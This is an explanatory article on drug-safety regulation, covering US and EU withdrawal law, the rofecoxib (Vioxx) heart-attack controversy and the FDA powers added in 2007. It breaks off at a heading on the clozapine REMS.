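Before approval, the company has to show that its drug is safe. The law in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 355* requires the government to refuse a drug, even without proof that it is dangerous, if the tests do not show that it is safe or if there is too little information to tell.

Under section 355(e), the government must withdraw a drug's approval if experience or data show that the drug is unsafe, or if new evidence, taken together with the old, shows that it "is not shown to be safe". The second test is easier to meet, because evidence can fall short of showing that a drug is safe without proving that it is harmful. Separate provisions cover drugs that turn out not to work and applications that contained false statements.

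The company is entitled to notice and the opportunity for a hearing. If it contests a withdrawal on safety grounds, it has to prove at the hearing that the drug is safe, according to a federal regulation (FindLaw, *Purpose; oral and written testimony; burden of proof*). The burden formally remains with the company, but the FDA has to bring enough evidence to reopen the question.

In *Hess & Clark, Division of Rhodia, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974), a federal appeals court considered when manufacturers must prove a product safe. The product was pellets of DES, a synthetic hormone that farmers implanted in cattle to make them gain weight faster. DES can cause cancer, and government tests had found residues in the animals 120 days after implantation. The FDA withdrew approval without a hearing and argued that the manufacturers now had to prove the pellets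 safe. The court ruled that the agency first had to produce evidence that the residues came from the pellets and might endanger people in the amounts found, and had to let the companies answer the test results. The court set the withdrawal aside, and the companies could keep selling the pellets in the meantime. The law on animal drugs uses the same "not shown to be safe" wording as the law on human medicines.

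If a drug poses an "imminent hazard", the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who heads the FDA's parent department, can suspend its approval at once and hold an expedited hearing afterwards. The Secretary cannot legally delegate this power, even to the head of the FDA. Under the eCFR's *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions*, the danger must require immediate correction and be too serious to continue during a hearing, but it need not have injured anyone yet. The government used the power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

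Companies can appeal to a federal court within 60 days of a withdrawal order. The court must accept the government's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, and an appeal does not automatically suspend the order. Many drugs instead leave the market as cerivastatin did, when the company agrees to an FDA request to withdraw them. This spares both sides a hearing, but the public never sees the evidence tested.

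### The precautionary principle in Europe

Article 116 of EU Directive 2001/83 requires authorities to suspend, revoke or change an authorisation if they consider that the medicine is harmful, does not work, has risks that outweigh its benefits or does not have the declared composition. As in the United States, the company has to make the case for initial approval.

In *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), the main case on withdrawal, the Court of First Instance applied an earlier version of these rules. The European Commission had ordered the withdrawal of several appetite suppressants in 2000, including phentermine and amfepramone. The court held that once a drug is approved, the authorities have to show that one of the legal grounds for withdrawal applies. But it read those grounds in light of the precautionary principle, which puts public health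 before economic interests. Authorities therefore need only solid evidence that raises reasonable doubts about a drug's safety or efficacy, and do not have to resolve the scientific uncertainty.

The Court of First Instance still ruled against the Commission. It found that the Commission had no power to order these withdrawals, and that experts had merely changed their view of how to judge the drugs' efficacy, without significant new evidence. The Commission appealed, but the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Full Court)* (2003) dismissed the appeal because the Commission lacked that power, without ruling on the precautionary reasoning.

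That reasoning still applied in a later case, when Artegodan sought damages. According to Lexploria's summary of the ruling, the Commission has wide discretion when the science is uncertain, but it must keep to the legal conditions for withdrawal and act if one of them is met. Salvatore (2017), in *An Illegitimate Decision to Withdraw Medicinal Products from the Market*, explains that a company is not automatically entitled to compensation when a court annuls a withdrawal. If it were, officials might wait for much stronger evidence, since they would risk paying for a mistaken withdrawal but not for a mistaken delay.

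### Reports that are not statistically significant

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered whether safety reports matter if they are not statistically significant. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy whose nasal versions contained zinc. Doctors and researchers had told the company about more than ten users who lost their sense of smell. Investors sued, arguing that Matrixx had misled them by not disclosing these reports. The company replied that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not have mattered to a reasonable investor.

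The court unanimously rejected that rule. It noted that doctors and the FDA often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so investors may reasonably care about it too. But it did not require companies to disclose every report. Whether a report matters depends on its source, content and context, such as whether a plausible mechanism exists. The case was about what investors should know, and the court did not decide whether Zicam had caused the loss of smell.

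### How sure a regulator should be

The evidence needed to restrict a drug should depend on the consequences of a wrong decision. Let p be the probability that the drug is harmful on balance. If it is not, restricting it deprives patients of a benefit B. If it is, leaving it unrestricted causes a net harm H, which is the damage minus any good the drug does.

The expected loss from restricting is (1 − p)B, and the expected loss from doing nothing is pH. Restriction is better when

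pH > (1 − p)B

which rearranges to

p > B/(B + H)

If the benefit at stake (B) is 1 and the harm (H) is 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. Once the probability that the drug causes the harm passes 20%, the regulator should restrict it, even if it is probably safe. If B and H are equal, the threshold is 50%. Waiting for 95% certainty is justified only if the benefit is at least 19 times the harm.

In the tinnitus example, a starting probability of 1% led to at most 10%, below the 20% threshold, while a starting probability of 25% led to as much as 78%. Two experts who agree about the threshold and the trial could therefore reasonably recommend opposite actions.

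A warning needs less evidence than a withdrawal because patients lose less from it if the drug is safe. If a warning loses a tenth of the benefit and prevents a quarter of the harm, then with the same B and H it is better than doing nothing once p exceeds 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Withdrawal loses another 0.9 units of benefit to prevent another 3 units of harm, so it becomes better than a warning once p exceeds 0.9/3.9, or about 23%.

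B also varies between patients. Most people on trovafloxacin could take another antibiotic, so they lost little when the FDA restricted it. A patient with a life-threatening infection might have had no good alternative, and the restriction still allowed the drug for such patients.

One reason to demand stronger proof is that B is easy to underestimate. Patients who are doing well on a drug seldom write to the regulator about it. Restrictions can also do harm, as the FDA's advisers feared when they considered epilepsy drugs in 2008. The agency had pooled 199 placebo-controlled trials and found that the drugs raised the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour by a factor of 1.8 (interval 1.24 to 2.66). The advisers supported a warning but voted against putting it in a prominent box, after discussing whether a box would lead to fewer prescriptions and worse care. The agency followed their advice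 and warned patients that suddenly stopping the drugs could be dangerous. A false alarm can also be hard to reverse, because a company may never relaunch a drug that it withdrew by mistake.

The case for acting on weaker evidence is strongest when the harm is severe and irreversible and patients have a good alternative. Waiting then leads to deaths, while acting does little harm even if the suspicion is wrong. Researchers may also never get proof, because few people would join a trial to find out whether a drug kills them. Under-reporting and patients dropping out of trials tend to hide harm, so the evidence can be weak even when the effect is not. The manufacturer usually has the most data and the money for further studies, but it has little reason to resolve doubt quickly if doubt always keeps the drug on sale.

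The Institute of Medicine wrote that some decisions might need 95% certainty, others 75% and others less than 50%, and it did not choose a single threshold. It recommended that the FDA first define the public health question, including the alternatives and the patients affected, then assess the benefits and risks, and then decide, taking legal and ethical considerations into account. Patients should have a say from the start, because they may accept risks that regulators would not. A high risk might be acceptable in a drug for advanced pancreatic cancer but not in one for migraine.

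Keeping the assessment separate from the decision matters because people who want a drug withdrawn may be tempted to overstate the evidence against it, and people who want to keep it may dismiss good studies. Some FDA scientists disagreed over the diabetes drug rosiglitazone partly because they wanted different levels of proof. The committee wanted the agency to publish such disagreements and how it resolved them. Outsiders could then see which values of B and H officials had assumed, though officials would not learn the true values this way.

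## Rofecoxib (Vioxx): four years from a heart-attack signal to withdrawal

In 2000 a large trial found five times as many heart attacks on rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, as on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck's explanation was that naproxen prevented heart attacks. Rofecoxib stayed on sale for another four years, until a trial that compared it with placebo also found harm. The Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the record of a hearing on the withdrawal, gives most of the main dates:

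| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1999 | The FDA approves rofecoxib for osteoarthritis and short-term pain |
| March 2000 | Merck completes the VIGOR trial |
| June 2000 | Merck sends the VIGOR results to the FDA |
| 8 February 2001 | The FDA's outside advisers discuss them |
| 11 April 2002 | The label changes |
| 30 September 2004 | The APPROVe trial stops and Merck withdraws the drug worldwide |
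| February 2005 | Advisers vote on whether the drug may return |

### How the drug may cause clots

Ibuprofen, naproxen and similar non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) block two forms of the enzyme cyclo-oxygenase, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to inflammation and pain, but COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so people who take NSAIDs for long periods can develop ulcers and dangerous bleeding. Merck developed rofecoxib to block COX-2 without blocking COX-1.

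Both forms also affect clotting, as Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom explained in *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (2004). Platelets, the blood cells that clump together to form clots, use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which encourages clumping and narrows blood vessels. The vessel lining uses COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which does the opposite. Older NSAIDs reduce both substances, but rofecoxib reduces only prostacyclin, which may make clotting more likely.

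This theory is plausible, but it does not fit all the evidence. If it were right, low-dose aspirin should cancel the extra risk, because aspirin stops platelets from making thromboxane. In a 2005 memo, *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, the senior FDA officials Jenkins and Seligman wrote that several studies found aspirin did not do this. Large trials also failed to show a difference in risk between other COX-2 drugs and two older NSAIDs, ibuprofen and diclofenac. Rofecoxib can raise blood pressure too, which may account for part of the harm.

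The FDA's reviewers had asked for more research on rofecoxib's effects on the heart when they first assessed the drug. The early trials had too few heart attacks and strokes to support a conclusion, according to Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review*.

### The VIGOR trial

Merck ran VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research) to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. The trial compared 50 mg of rofecoxib a day with a standard dose of naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, for a median of nine months. Merck set the rofecoxib dose at twice the highest approved for long-term use because it wanted a worst-case estimate of bleeding. Participants were not allowed to take aspirin.

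Rofecoxib halved the rate of ulcers, bleeds and other serious stomach problems compared with naproxen. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. Each group had about 2,700 person-years of follow-up, so the relative risk was 5.00 (interval 1.68 to 20.13). Patients on rofecoxib had about six extra heart attacks for every 1,000 treated for a year.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the two drugs had the same effect on the heart, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur about once in 650 trials. Researchers who look at dozens of outcomes will find some surprising splits, but people at Merck had worried about heart problems in advance. In March 2000, Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, wrote to colleagues that the heart problems were "clearly there" and were "mechanism based as we worried it was". The email became public through lawsuits,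 and Berman (2021) quotes it in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, a highly critical account of the company.

### Three missing heart attacks

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published VIGOR in November 2000. The article reported the stomach results as the risk on rofecoxib relative to naproxen, but it reversed the comparison for heart attacks and gave a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen. Readers had to work out that the risk of a heart attack was four to five times as high on rofecoxib.

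The article also left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, an editorial by the journal's editors, set out the figures with and without them:

| Patients | Heart attacks, rofecoxib v naproxen | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All, as submitted | 17 v 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| All, complete | 20 v 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
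| Those with no medical need for aspirin, as submitted | 9 v 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| Those with no medical need for aspirin, complete | 12 v 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

The submitted figures covered events up to 10 February 2000, about five weeks before the trial ended. The editors had known about the three heart attacks since 2001, when the FDA published the full data, but had assumed that the authors learned of them too late to include them. In November 2005 the editors saw a subpoenaed memo showing that at least two authors had known about the heart attacks by July 2000, more than four months before publication. Someone had also deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before Merck's team submitted it.

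The authors replied that the three cases did not change their conclusions. This is fair for the trial as a whole, where the excess of heart attacks was large with or without them, but less convincing for the article's suggestion that the danger was confined to patients who should have been taking aspirin. All three cases occurred in the other patients and raised their relative risk to 3. Even without these cases, that group had too few heart attacks to show that the drug was safe for them.

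The FDA had the complete figures, so the omission mainly misled doctors. Berman reports that the journal sold 929,000 reprints of the article, mostly to Merck, and blames the editors for not requesting the actual numbers of heart attacks before publication.

### Did naproxen protect the heart?

Merck had some grounds for its explanation. Naproxen stops platelets from clumping, as aspirin does. Merck also had interim results from placebo-controlled trials of rofecoxib in people with memory problems or early Alzheimer's disease that showed no excess of heart attacks and strokes. Its trials against other NSAIDs showed no excess either, according to *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), the company's later submission to the FDA. Langton and colleagues write that regulators in Australia and elsewhere accepted the explanation.

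But the FDA reviewer Shari Targum pointed out that no trial had tested whether naproxen prevents heart attacks. Alise Reicin, a Merck scientist and VIGOR author, looked for evidence that any NSAID protects the heart and found only one study, which was about a different drug, flurbiprofen. In January 2001 Scolnick told Merck's chief executive it was impossible to prove that naproxen accounted for the whole difference.

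The biggest problem with the naproxen explanation was the size of the difference. If rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen would have had to prevent 16 of 20 heart attacks, or 80%. Aspirin prevents about 30%, according to four trials that Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol reviewed in 2001. Even if the true relative risk was 1.68, the lowest value in VIGOR's confidence interval, naproxen would have had to prevent 40%.

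Without the missing cases, the lower end of the interval is 1.39, and naproxen would have had to prevent only 28% of heart attacks. An effect as strong as aspirin's could therefore just about explain the submitted figures, but not the complete ones.

Better evidence on naproxen came mostly from 2002 onwards. A team led by Peter Jüni at the University of Bern pooled 11 observational studies and found 14% fewer heart attacks among naproxen users (relative risk 0.86, confidence interval 0.75 to 0.99). Merck-funded studies found more protection than the others. If naproxen does prevent 14% of heart attacks, VIGOR's relative risk of 5 falls only to 4.3. Preliminary results from another trial, comparing naproxen, the COX-2 drug celecoxib and placebo, showed the most deaths, heart attacks and strokes on naproxen.

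The explanation also mattered less to patients than to Merck, because a person choosing between the two drugs faced a higher risk of heart attack on rofecoxib whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Targum concluded that naproxen would be the better choice for the heart, although patients had to weigh that against the risk of bleeding.

### The advisers' meeting and the label

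Merck wanted to use VIGOR to remove the stomach warning from rofecoxib's label and add rheumatoid arthritis to the drug's approved uses. The FDA took the results to its Arthritis Advisory Committee on 8 February 2001. The advisers agreed that rofecoxib was safer for the stomach. The cardiologist Steven Nissen suggested that naproxen's protection of the heart explained at least part of the difference in heart attacks, because the heart attack rate on naproxen resembled the rate in a recent aspirin trial. The chair, Nigel Harris, warned that this comparison was weaker than the other evidence the committee had.

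The committee recommended that the label describe both the stomach and the heart results. None of its members proposed withdrawing the drug, and they did not call for a trial to settle the question. Six months later, Nissen and two colleagues published a review of much the same data in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and called such a trial "mandatory".

Changing the label took another 14 months. The FDA could not simply order a company to change a label until a 2007 law allowed it, so it had to negotiate the wording with Merck. The April 2002 label advised caution in patients with heart disease caused by narrowed arteries, but it placed the heart findings below the stomach findings and outside the "Warnings" section. It also added rheumatoid arthritis as an approved use, which Merck had requested. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, later testified that the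 new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

Merck kept promoting the drug throughout. It announced the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" in one press release, and it trained sales staff to evade doctors' questions about heart attacks in an exercise called "Dodgeball Vioxx". In 2000 Merck had considered a trial to measure the heart risk, but wrote in an internal document that there was no "compelling marketing need" for one, according to Berman. In 2002 it drew up a protocol for a study of cardiovascular outcomes.

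### What the pooled trials could show

Two groups later asked what researchers would have found by pooling the trials as the results arrived, a method called cumulative meta-analysis. Jüni's team published first, five weeks after the withdrawal. The trials they pooled from before VIGOR had only 16 heart attacks among 5,193 patients, with no sign of an excess. By the end of 2000, the total had reached 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk was 2.30 (interval 1.22 to 4.33). The team concluded that Merck should have withdrawn rofecoxib several years earlier.

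That figure combines trials with different comparison groups. By late 2001, with 64 heart attacks in all, the separate results were:

| Rofecoxib compared with | Relative risk of heart attack (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Naproxen | 2.93 (1.36 to 6.33) |
| Other NSAIDs | 1.55 (0.55 to 4.36) |
| Placebo | 1.04 (0.34 to 3.12) |

This pattern, with a clear excess only against naproxen, fits Merck's explanation. Jüni's team tested whether the three results differed and got a P value of 0.41, so the pattern could easily be due to chance. But with so few heart attacks, the test could also easily have missed a real difference. The placebo result is compatible with anything from a two-thirds reduction in risk to a tripling. At the end of 2000, the pooled trials gave good evidence that rofecoxib was worse for the heart than the alternatives, especially naproxen, but could not show that it was worse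 than placebo.

Joseph Ross and colleagues tried to fill this gap in 2009 by pooling only Merck's placebo-controlled trials, 30 in all. They counted deaths from any cause as well as heart attacks, strokes and other clots, which gave them more events but a less specific result:

| Data available by | Relative risk (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) | 0.07 |
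| June 2001 | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) | 0.05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) | below 0.001 |

The first estimate was high but very uncertain, and it fell sharply within six months as more data arrived. Someone who acted on it would have been right that there was a risk but would probably have overestimated it.

Repeated testing of the accumulating data makes the June 2001 and April 2002 results weaker than they appear. With four equally spaced tests, each P value has to be below about 0.018 to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. The June 2001 result is well above that limit and the April 2002 result is just above it, so by this strict standard the placebo trials did not establish harm until after the label change. In the analysis by Jüni's team, the P value at the end of 2000 was 0.010. That is below the limit of about 0.022 that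 would apply if researchers had tested once a year, but just above the limit if they had tested after each new result, 13 times in all.

The FDA could have acted without results that met this standard. Suppose that after VIGOR an assessor put the probability that rofecoxib caused heart attacks at 50%. By the formula in the last section, a P value of 0.07 from the placebo trials could raise that probability to at most 84%. Most patients could take another painkiller, so even a 50% probability might have justified a restriction.

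Merck had the data all along, but outsiders could not have done Ross's analysis in 2001. Six of the trials were unpublished and came to light only through lawsuits against Merck, and they included 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe, according to MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?*. A Merck spokesman told MDedge that the analysis "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions". All its authors had worked as consultants for people suing Merck, which is a reason to check their choices carefully, including the decision to count all deaths.

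Merck had pooled its own trials in 2001 and reported no excess of cardiovascular events compared with placebo or with NSAIDs other than naproxen. One reason may be that Merck counted heart attacks together with strokes and deaths from vascular disease. In the trials that Jüni's team pooled, rofecoxib had almost no effect on strokes (relative risk 1.02), so including them diluted the excess of heart attacks. The relative risk was 2.24 for heart attacks alone and 1.55 for all serious cardiovascular events.

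### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Merck designed APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx) to test whether rofecoxib stops bowel polyps from coming back. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) describes the trial. Researchers randomly assigned 2,586 people to take 25 mg of rofecoxib a day, the highest recommended long-term dose, or a placebo, and planned to treat them for three years. An outside committee that did not know who was taking rofecoxib reviewed possible heart attacks, strokes and other clots.

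The committee confirmed such events in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92 (interval 1.19 to 3.11). This was about one extra case for every 140 patients treated for a year. Naproxen could not explain the difference, because nobody in the comparison group was taking it. The trial's safety board recommended stopping the trial about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. Three weeks before the withdrawal, according to Langton and colleagues, Merck had faxed Australian doctors a letter to reassure them about rofecoxib's effects on the heart.

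Merck emphasised that the extra risk had appeared only after 18 months of treatment, which suggested that people who had taken the drug for less time were safe. Bresalier and colleagues reported the same pattern in the APPROVe article, but they had not planned that analysis in advance. The pattern also conflicted with VIGOR, where the two groups' risks began to diverge after about two months. In 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected the APPROVe article because it had misdescribed a statistical test. According to NEJM Clinician (2006), the journal's statistical consultant found that the data could not show that shorter treatment was safe.

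The original analysis counted events only until 14 days after a patient's last dose. Researchers later tried to follow everyone for at least a year after treatment and reported the results in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008). There were 59 heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular or unknown causes in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group, a hazard ratio of 1.79 (confidence interval 1.17 to 2.73). The ratio did not change much over time. The results were compatible with a risk that began early and lasted for a year after patients stopped taking the drug.

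### Graham's estimate

Graham had spent three years studying the records of the Kaiser Permanente health plan in California. The study covered 1.39 million people, including 26,748 who had taken rofecoxib, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Compared with celecoxib, high-dose rofecoxib raised the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death 3.7-fold, and lower doses raised it 1.5-fold.

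In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham told the Senate Finance Committee that FDA managers had pressed for changes to the study's conclusion that doctors should not prescribe the high dose. At a meeting eight days before the withdrawal, one manager called the study "a scientific rumor". In August the agency had approved rofecoxib for children with rheumatoid arthritis. FDA officials defended their record at the same hearing.

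Graham also argued that the FDA treated a drug as safe until the agency was 95% certain it caused harm, whereas most people would take an umbrella if the chance of rain was 80%. He confused statistical significance with the probability of harm, but his complaint is reasonable, especially when nobody is running a trial large enough to produce a significant result.

The testimony became famous for its estimates of how many Americans rofecoxib had harmed. The Kaiser results implied almost 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. Graham considered this too low and gave a range of 88,000 to 139,000, based on the risks in APPROVe and VIGOR. He said 30% to 40% of these people had probably died.

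VIGOR is a poor basis for such an estimate. Its rofecoxib patients took double the highest dose recommended for long-term use, and if naproxen protects the heart even slightly, comparing the two drugs exaggerates rofecoxib's effect.

A rough check with APPROVe alone gives a lower figure. There were 21 heart attacks in 3,059 person-years on rofecoxib and 9 in 3,327 on placebo, so the drug caused about four extra heart attacks per 1,000 person-years. About two million people were taking rofecoxib when Merck withdrew it. If all of them were American and the number of users had been constant since the launch, the drug would have caused roughly 45,000 heart attacks in the United States.

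Graham's range implies that ordinary users had two to three times the extra risk of APPROVe's patients. This is possible, because trials tend to leave out people with heart disease. Jüni's team calculated that rofecoxib would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 patients like those in the arthritis trials, but one for every 70 patients in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, where the background rate of heart attacks was eight times as high.

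The estimate of deaths has less support. Ten patients died in each group of APPROVe, including five on rofecoxib and four on placebo who died of a heart attack or suddenly of heart disease. These numbers do not show a large increase in deaths, but they are too small to rule one out.

Other estimates of the harm have larger problems. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while rofecoxib was on sale and closely tracked prescriptions of COX-2 drugs, but anything else that changed during those years could have contributed. In their study of British records, Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million extra events worldwide. That figure applies the excess in APPROVe to all 80 million people who took the drug, as if each had taken it for as long as the trial's patients, though many used it only for short-term pain.

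### The vote on bringing the drug back

In February 2005 the FDA asked 32 outside advisers to consider rofecoxib and two other COX-2 drugs, celecoxib and valdecoxib. They voted 17 to 15 to allow rofecoxib back on the market. *The New York Times* reported that ten of the voters had ties to the drug industry, enough to change the result.

There was evidence for allowing rofecoxib back on the market. It was the only COX-2 drug proven to cause less serious bleeding than an older NSAID. Long trials in Alzheimer's patients had not shown the significant excess of cardiovascular events seen in APPROVe, and in a trial of celecoxib, patients taking the drug had also had more heart attacks and strokes than those taking placebo. Jenkins and Seligman concluded that all three COX-2 drugs were harmful to the heart, but that the evidence did not show which was worst, or that the drugs as a group were worse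 than older NSAIDs.

Their memo of 6 April 2005 recommended a boxed warning about heart risks on every prescription NSAID, including naproxen. They also wanted Pfizer to withdraw valdecoxib, which could cause life-threatening skin reactions and had no proven advantage. If Merck proposed to sell rofecoxib again, they wanted the FDA's new Drug Safety Oversight Board and another advisory committee to review the plan first, but Merck never brought the drug back.

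## The powers the FDA gained in 2007

While rofecoxib was on sale, the FDA could ask Merck to add a warning to the label but could not order it to. After Merck withdrew the drug, the agency asked the Institute of Medicine to review how the United States monitors medicines after approval. The institute's committee reported in September 2006, and a year later Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The act lets the FDA order safety studies, label changes and limits on distribution, and fine companies that refuse.

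### What the FDA could compel before the Act

The FDA had great influence over a company waiting for approval, because any delay cost the company sales. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), most of that influence ended once the drug was approved. From then on the agency could not make a company change a label, restrict who prescribed the drug or finish a study it had promised. It could try to withdraw the drug, but companies knew it would hesitate to take a medicine away from patients who needed it.

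Lawyers had argued for decades about whether the FDA could order studies. The agency interpreted its power to demand "records and reports" as covering them, but several of its commissioners admitted that a court might disagree. A government panel proposed an explicit power in 1977, and a bill granting it passed the Senate in 1979 but failed in the House. So the FDA mostly had to ask companies for studies, and no law or regulation required 91% of those they agreed to between 1990 and 2004. In 2005, 65% of the outstanding studies had not begun, though they were not yet overdue, and companies had failed to send 47% of the progress reports they owed.

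The FDA did have a clear power to require studies of drugs with accelerated approval. It grants this approval on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, if the company promises a trial to confirm the benefit. The only penalty for breaking that promise was withdrawal of the drug. In an FDA study of eight such drugs, the required trials took ten years on average.

### What the committee recommended and Congress adopted

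The committee wanted the FDA to be able to impose conditions on a drug at any time, chosen to fit the risk. The agency might require a new warning or a further trial, for example, or allow only specially trained doctors to prescribe the drug. The FDA could enforce these conditions with fines and injunctions.

It also proposed a symbol on the label of every new drug, normally for two years, so that patients would know its risks were not fully understood. Companies would not advertise the drug to the public during that time. Within five years, the FDA would review everything known about the drug. The model for the symbol was Britain's black triangle, which marks new drugs for which doctors are asked to report every suspected reaction, however mild. Doctors were still five times as likely to report a serious reaction as a minor one, and the committee acknowledged that the triangle might not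 have increased reporting at all.

The drug industry's trade association replied that it would be a mistake to think the system was seriously flawed, according to the Los Angeles Times (2006). But Congress had to pass some drug legislation in 2007, because the fees that companies pay the FDA were about to expire. These fees supplied 44.7% of the budget for human drugs, and renewing them was the main reason for the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)* (2010). The Act added $225 million in fees for drug safety over five years. It also allowed fees to pay for monitoring a drug beyond its first three years on sale, which had been the limit.

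The final text, U.S. Congress' *110th Congress Public Law 85*, contains most of the conditions the committee wanted, but neither the symbol nor the advertising ban. The committee had warned that a ban might violate the constitutional protection of commercial speech. Instead of a ban, the Act lets the FDA require companies to submit a television advertisement 45 days before it runs. The agency can recommend changes, but it can only require the advertisement to disclose a serious risk already on the label or, for up to two years, the date of approval. In place of the five-year review, the Act required the agency to publish a summary of the adverse reaction reports on each drug 18 months after approval or once 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later.

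### Required studies

Under section 505(o)(3) of the amended drug law, the FDA can order a company to investigate a known serious risk or a signal of one. It can also order a search for an unexpected serious risk if existing data suggest there might be one. Once a drug is on sale, the agency can make such an order only if it has new safety information, which can come from a new analysis of old data.

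The FDA can order a study only if spontaneous reports and Sentinel cannot answer a safety question, and a clinical trial only if a study could not answer it either. If the agency had had this power after the VIGOR results in 2000, it could probably have ordered the trial of rofecoxib's heart risks that Nissen and colleagues called for the following year.

The company must propose a timetable and report its progress every year. A company that misses a deadline without good cause breaks the law, and the FDA decides what counts as good cause.

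In fiscal year 2024, companies were on schedule with 1,147 of 1,636 open required studies, or 70%, according to RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*. The total includes studies required under other laws, such as trials in children. The percentage can overstate compliance because it includes newly ordered studies, which have had no time to fall behind. It can also understate compliance because a study counts as off schedule if the company missed any date in the original timetable, even for an early step such as enrolling patients.

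It is more informative to follow particular drugs for several years. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* did this for cancer drugs, with a median follow-up of 7.5 years after FDA approval. For 17 approved uses, the FDA had asked for further clinical studies:

| Status in December 2018 | Approved uses |
|---|---|
| All studies finished on time | 5 |
| All studies finished, but with a delay | 8 |
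| Studies still open and on schedule | 2 |
| Studies still open and late | 2 |

Companies were therefore late for 10 of the 17, or 59%, with a confidence interval of about 36% to 78%. The median delay was zero months, but this treats as on time five cases in which the FDA released the company from its obligation. Companies did worse in Europe, where they met all their obligations on time for only one approved use and the median delay was ten months.

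The FDA still accepts voluntary commitments, but few are now clinical studies. The share was only 15% for drugs approved between 2009 and 2012, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Most of the other commitments dealt with product quality. Before the Act, when the term "commitment" also covered required studies, the share was 74%. The agency seems to have turned many of the studies it once requested into requirements it can enforce.

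### Ordered label changes

Section 505(o)(4) sets a timetable for changing a label:

1. The FDA notifies the company of new safety information that it believes belongs on the label.
2. Within 30 days, the company proposes new wording or explains why it thinks no change is needed.
3. If the FDA disagrees, the two sides have up to 30 days to negotiate, unless the agency decides to extend the talks.
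4. Within 15 days of the end of the talks, the FDA may order the change it considers appropriate.
5. The company has 15 days to submit the new label, or five days to appeal.

The process takes at most 90 days unless there is an extension or an appeal, and the FDA can shorten this to protect public health. For rofecoxib, 14 months passed between the advisers' meeting and the new label. The possibility of an order also strengthens the FDA's position in the earlier steps, because a company that holds out for softer wording risks having the agency impose its own.

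But the timetable starts only when the FDA notifies the company, and the agency has no deadline for doing so. It ordered the NAION warning on GLP-1 drugs 28 months after the study that first alerted it to the problem.

### How a REMS works

Before 2007 the FDA sometimes negotiated limits on a dangerous drug's distribution, as it did for isotretinoin, an acne medicine that causes birth defects. The agency's willingness to do so depended partly on how its chief lawyer at the time interpreted the law. The Act replaced these arrangements with the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS).

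The FDA can require a REMS at approval if it decides that a drug's benefits would not outweigh its risks without one. It considers how many people will use the drug and for how long, how serious their illness is, how much the drug should help, and how common the feared harm is without the drug. It can also require a REMS later if it learns of new safety information, and the company then normally has 120 days to propose one. The company can dispute the contents of the REMS before a board of government scientists, but not the decision to require it.

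The mildest programmes involve a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. The FDA can impose the strictest conditions only if it would otherwise have to refuse or withdraw the drug. It can then limit prescribing to trained doctors, limit dispensing to certified pharmacies or hospitals, require a laboratory result before each supply, or enrol every patient in a registry. It must avoid unduly burdening patients, especially those who are seriously ill or live far from medical care.

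It is hard to tell whether a REMS works. The conditions usually apply to everyone who takes the drug, so there is no comparison group. If few patients come to harm, the programme may have protected them, or the risk may have been lower than the FDA feared. The company must assess its own programme after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year. The FDA must also have its outside advisers evaluate the strict conditions at least once a year, but the law allows that evaluation to cover only one drug.

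### Why the FDA lifted the clozapine REMS

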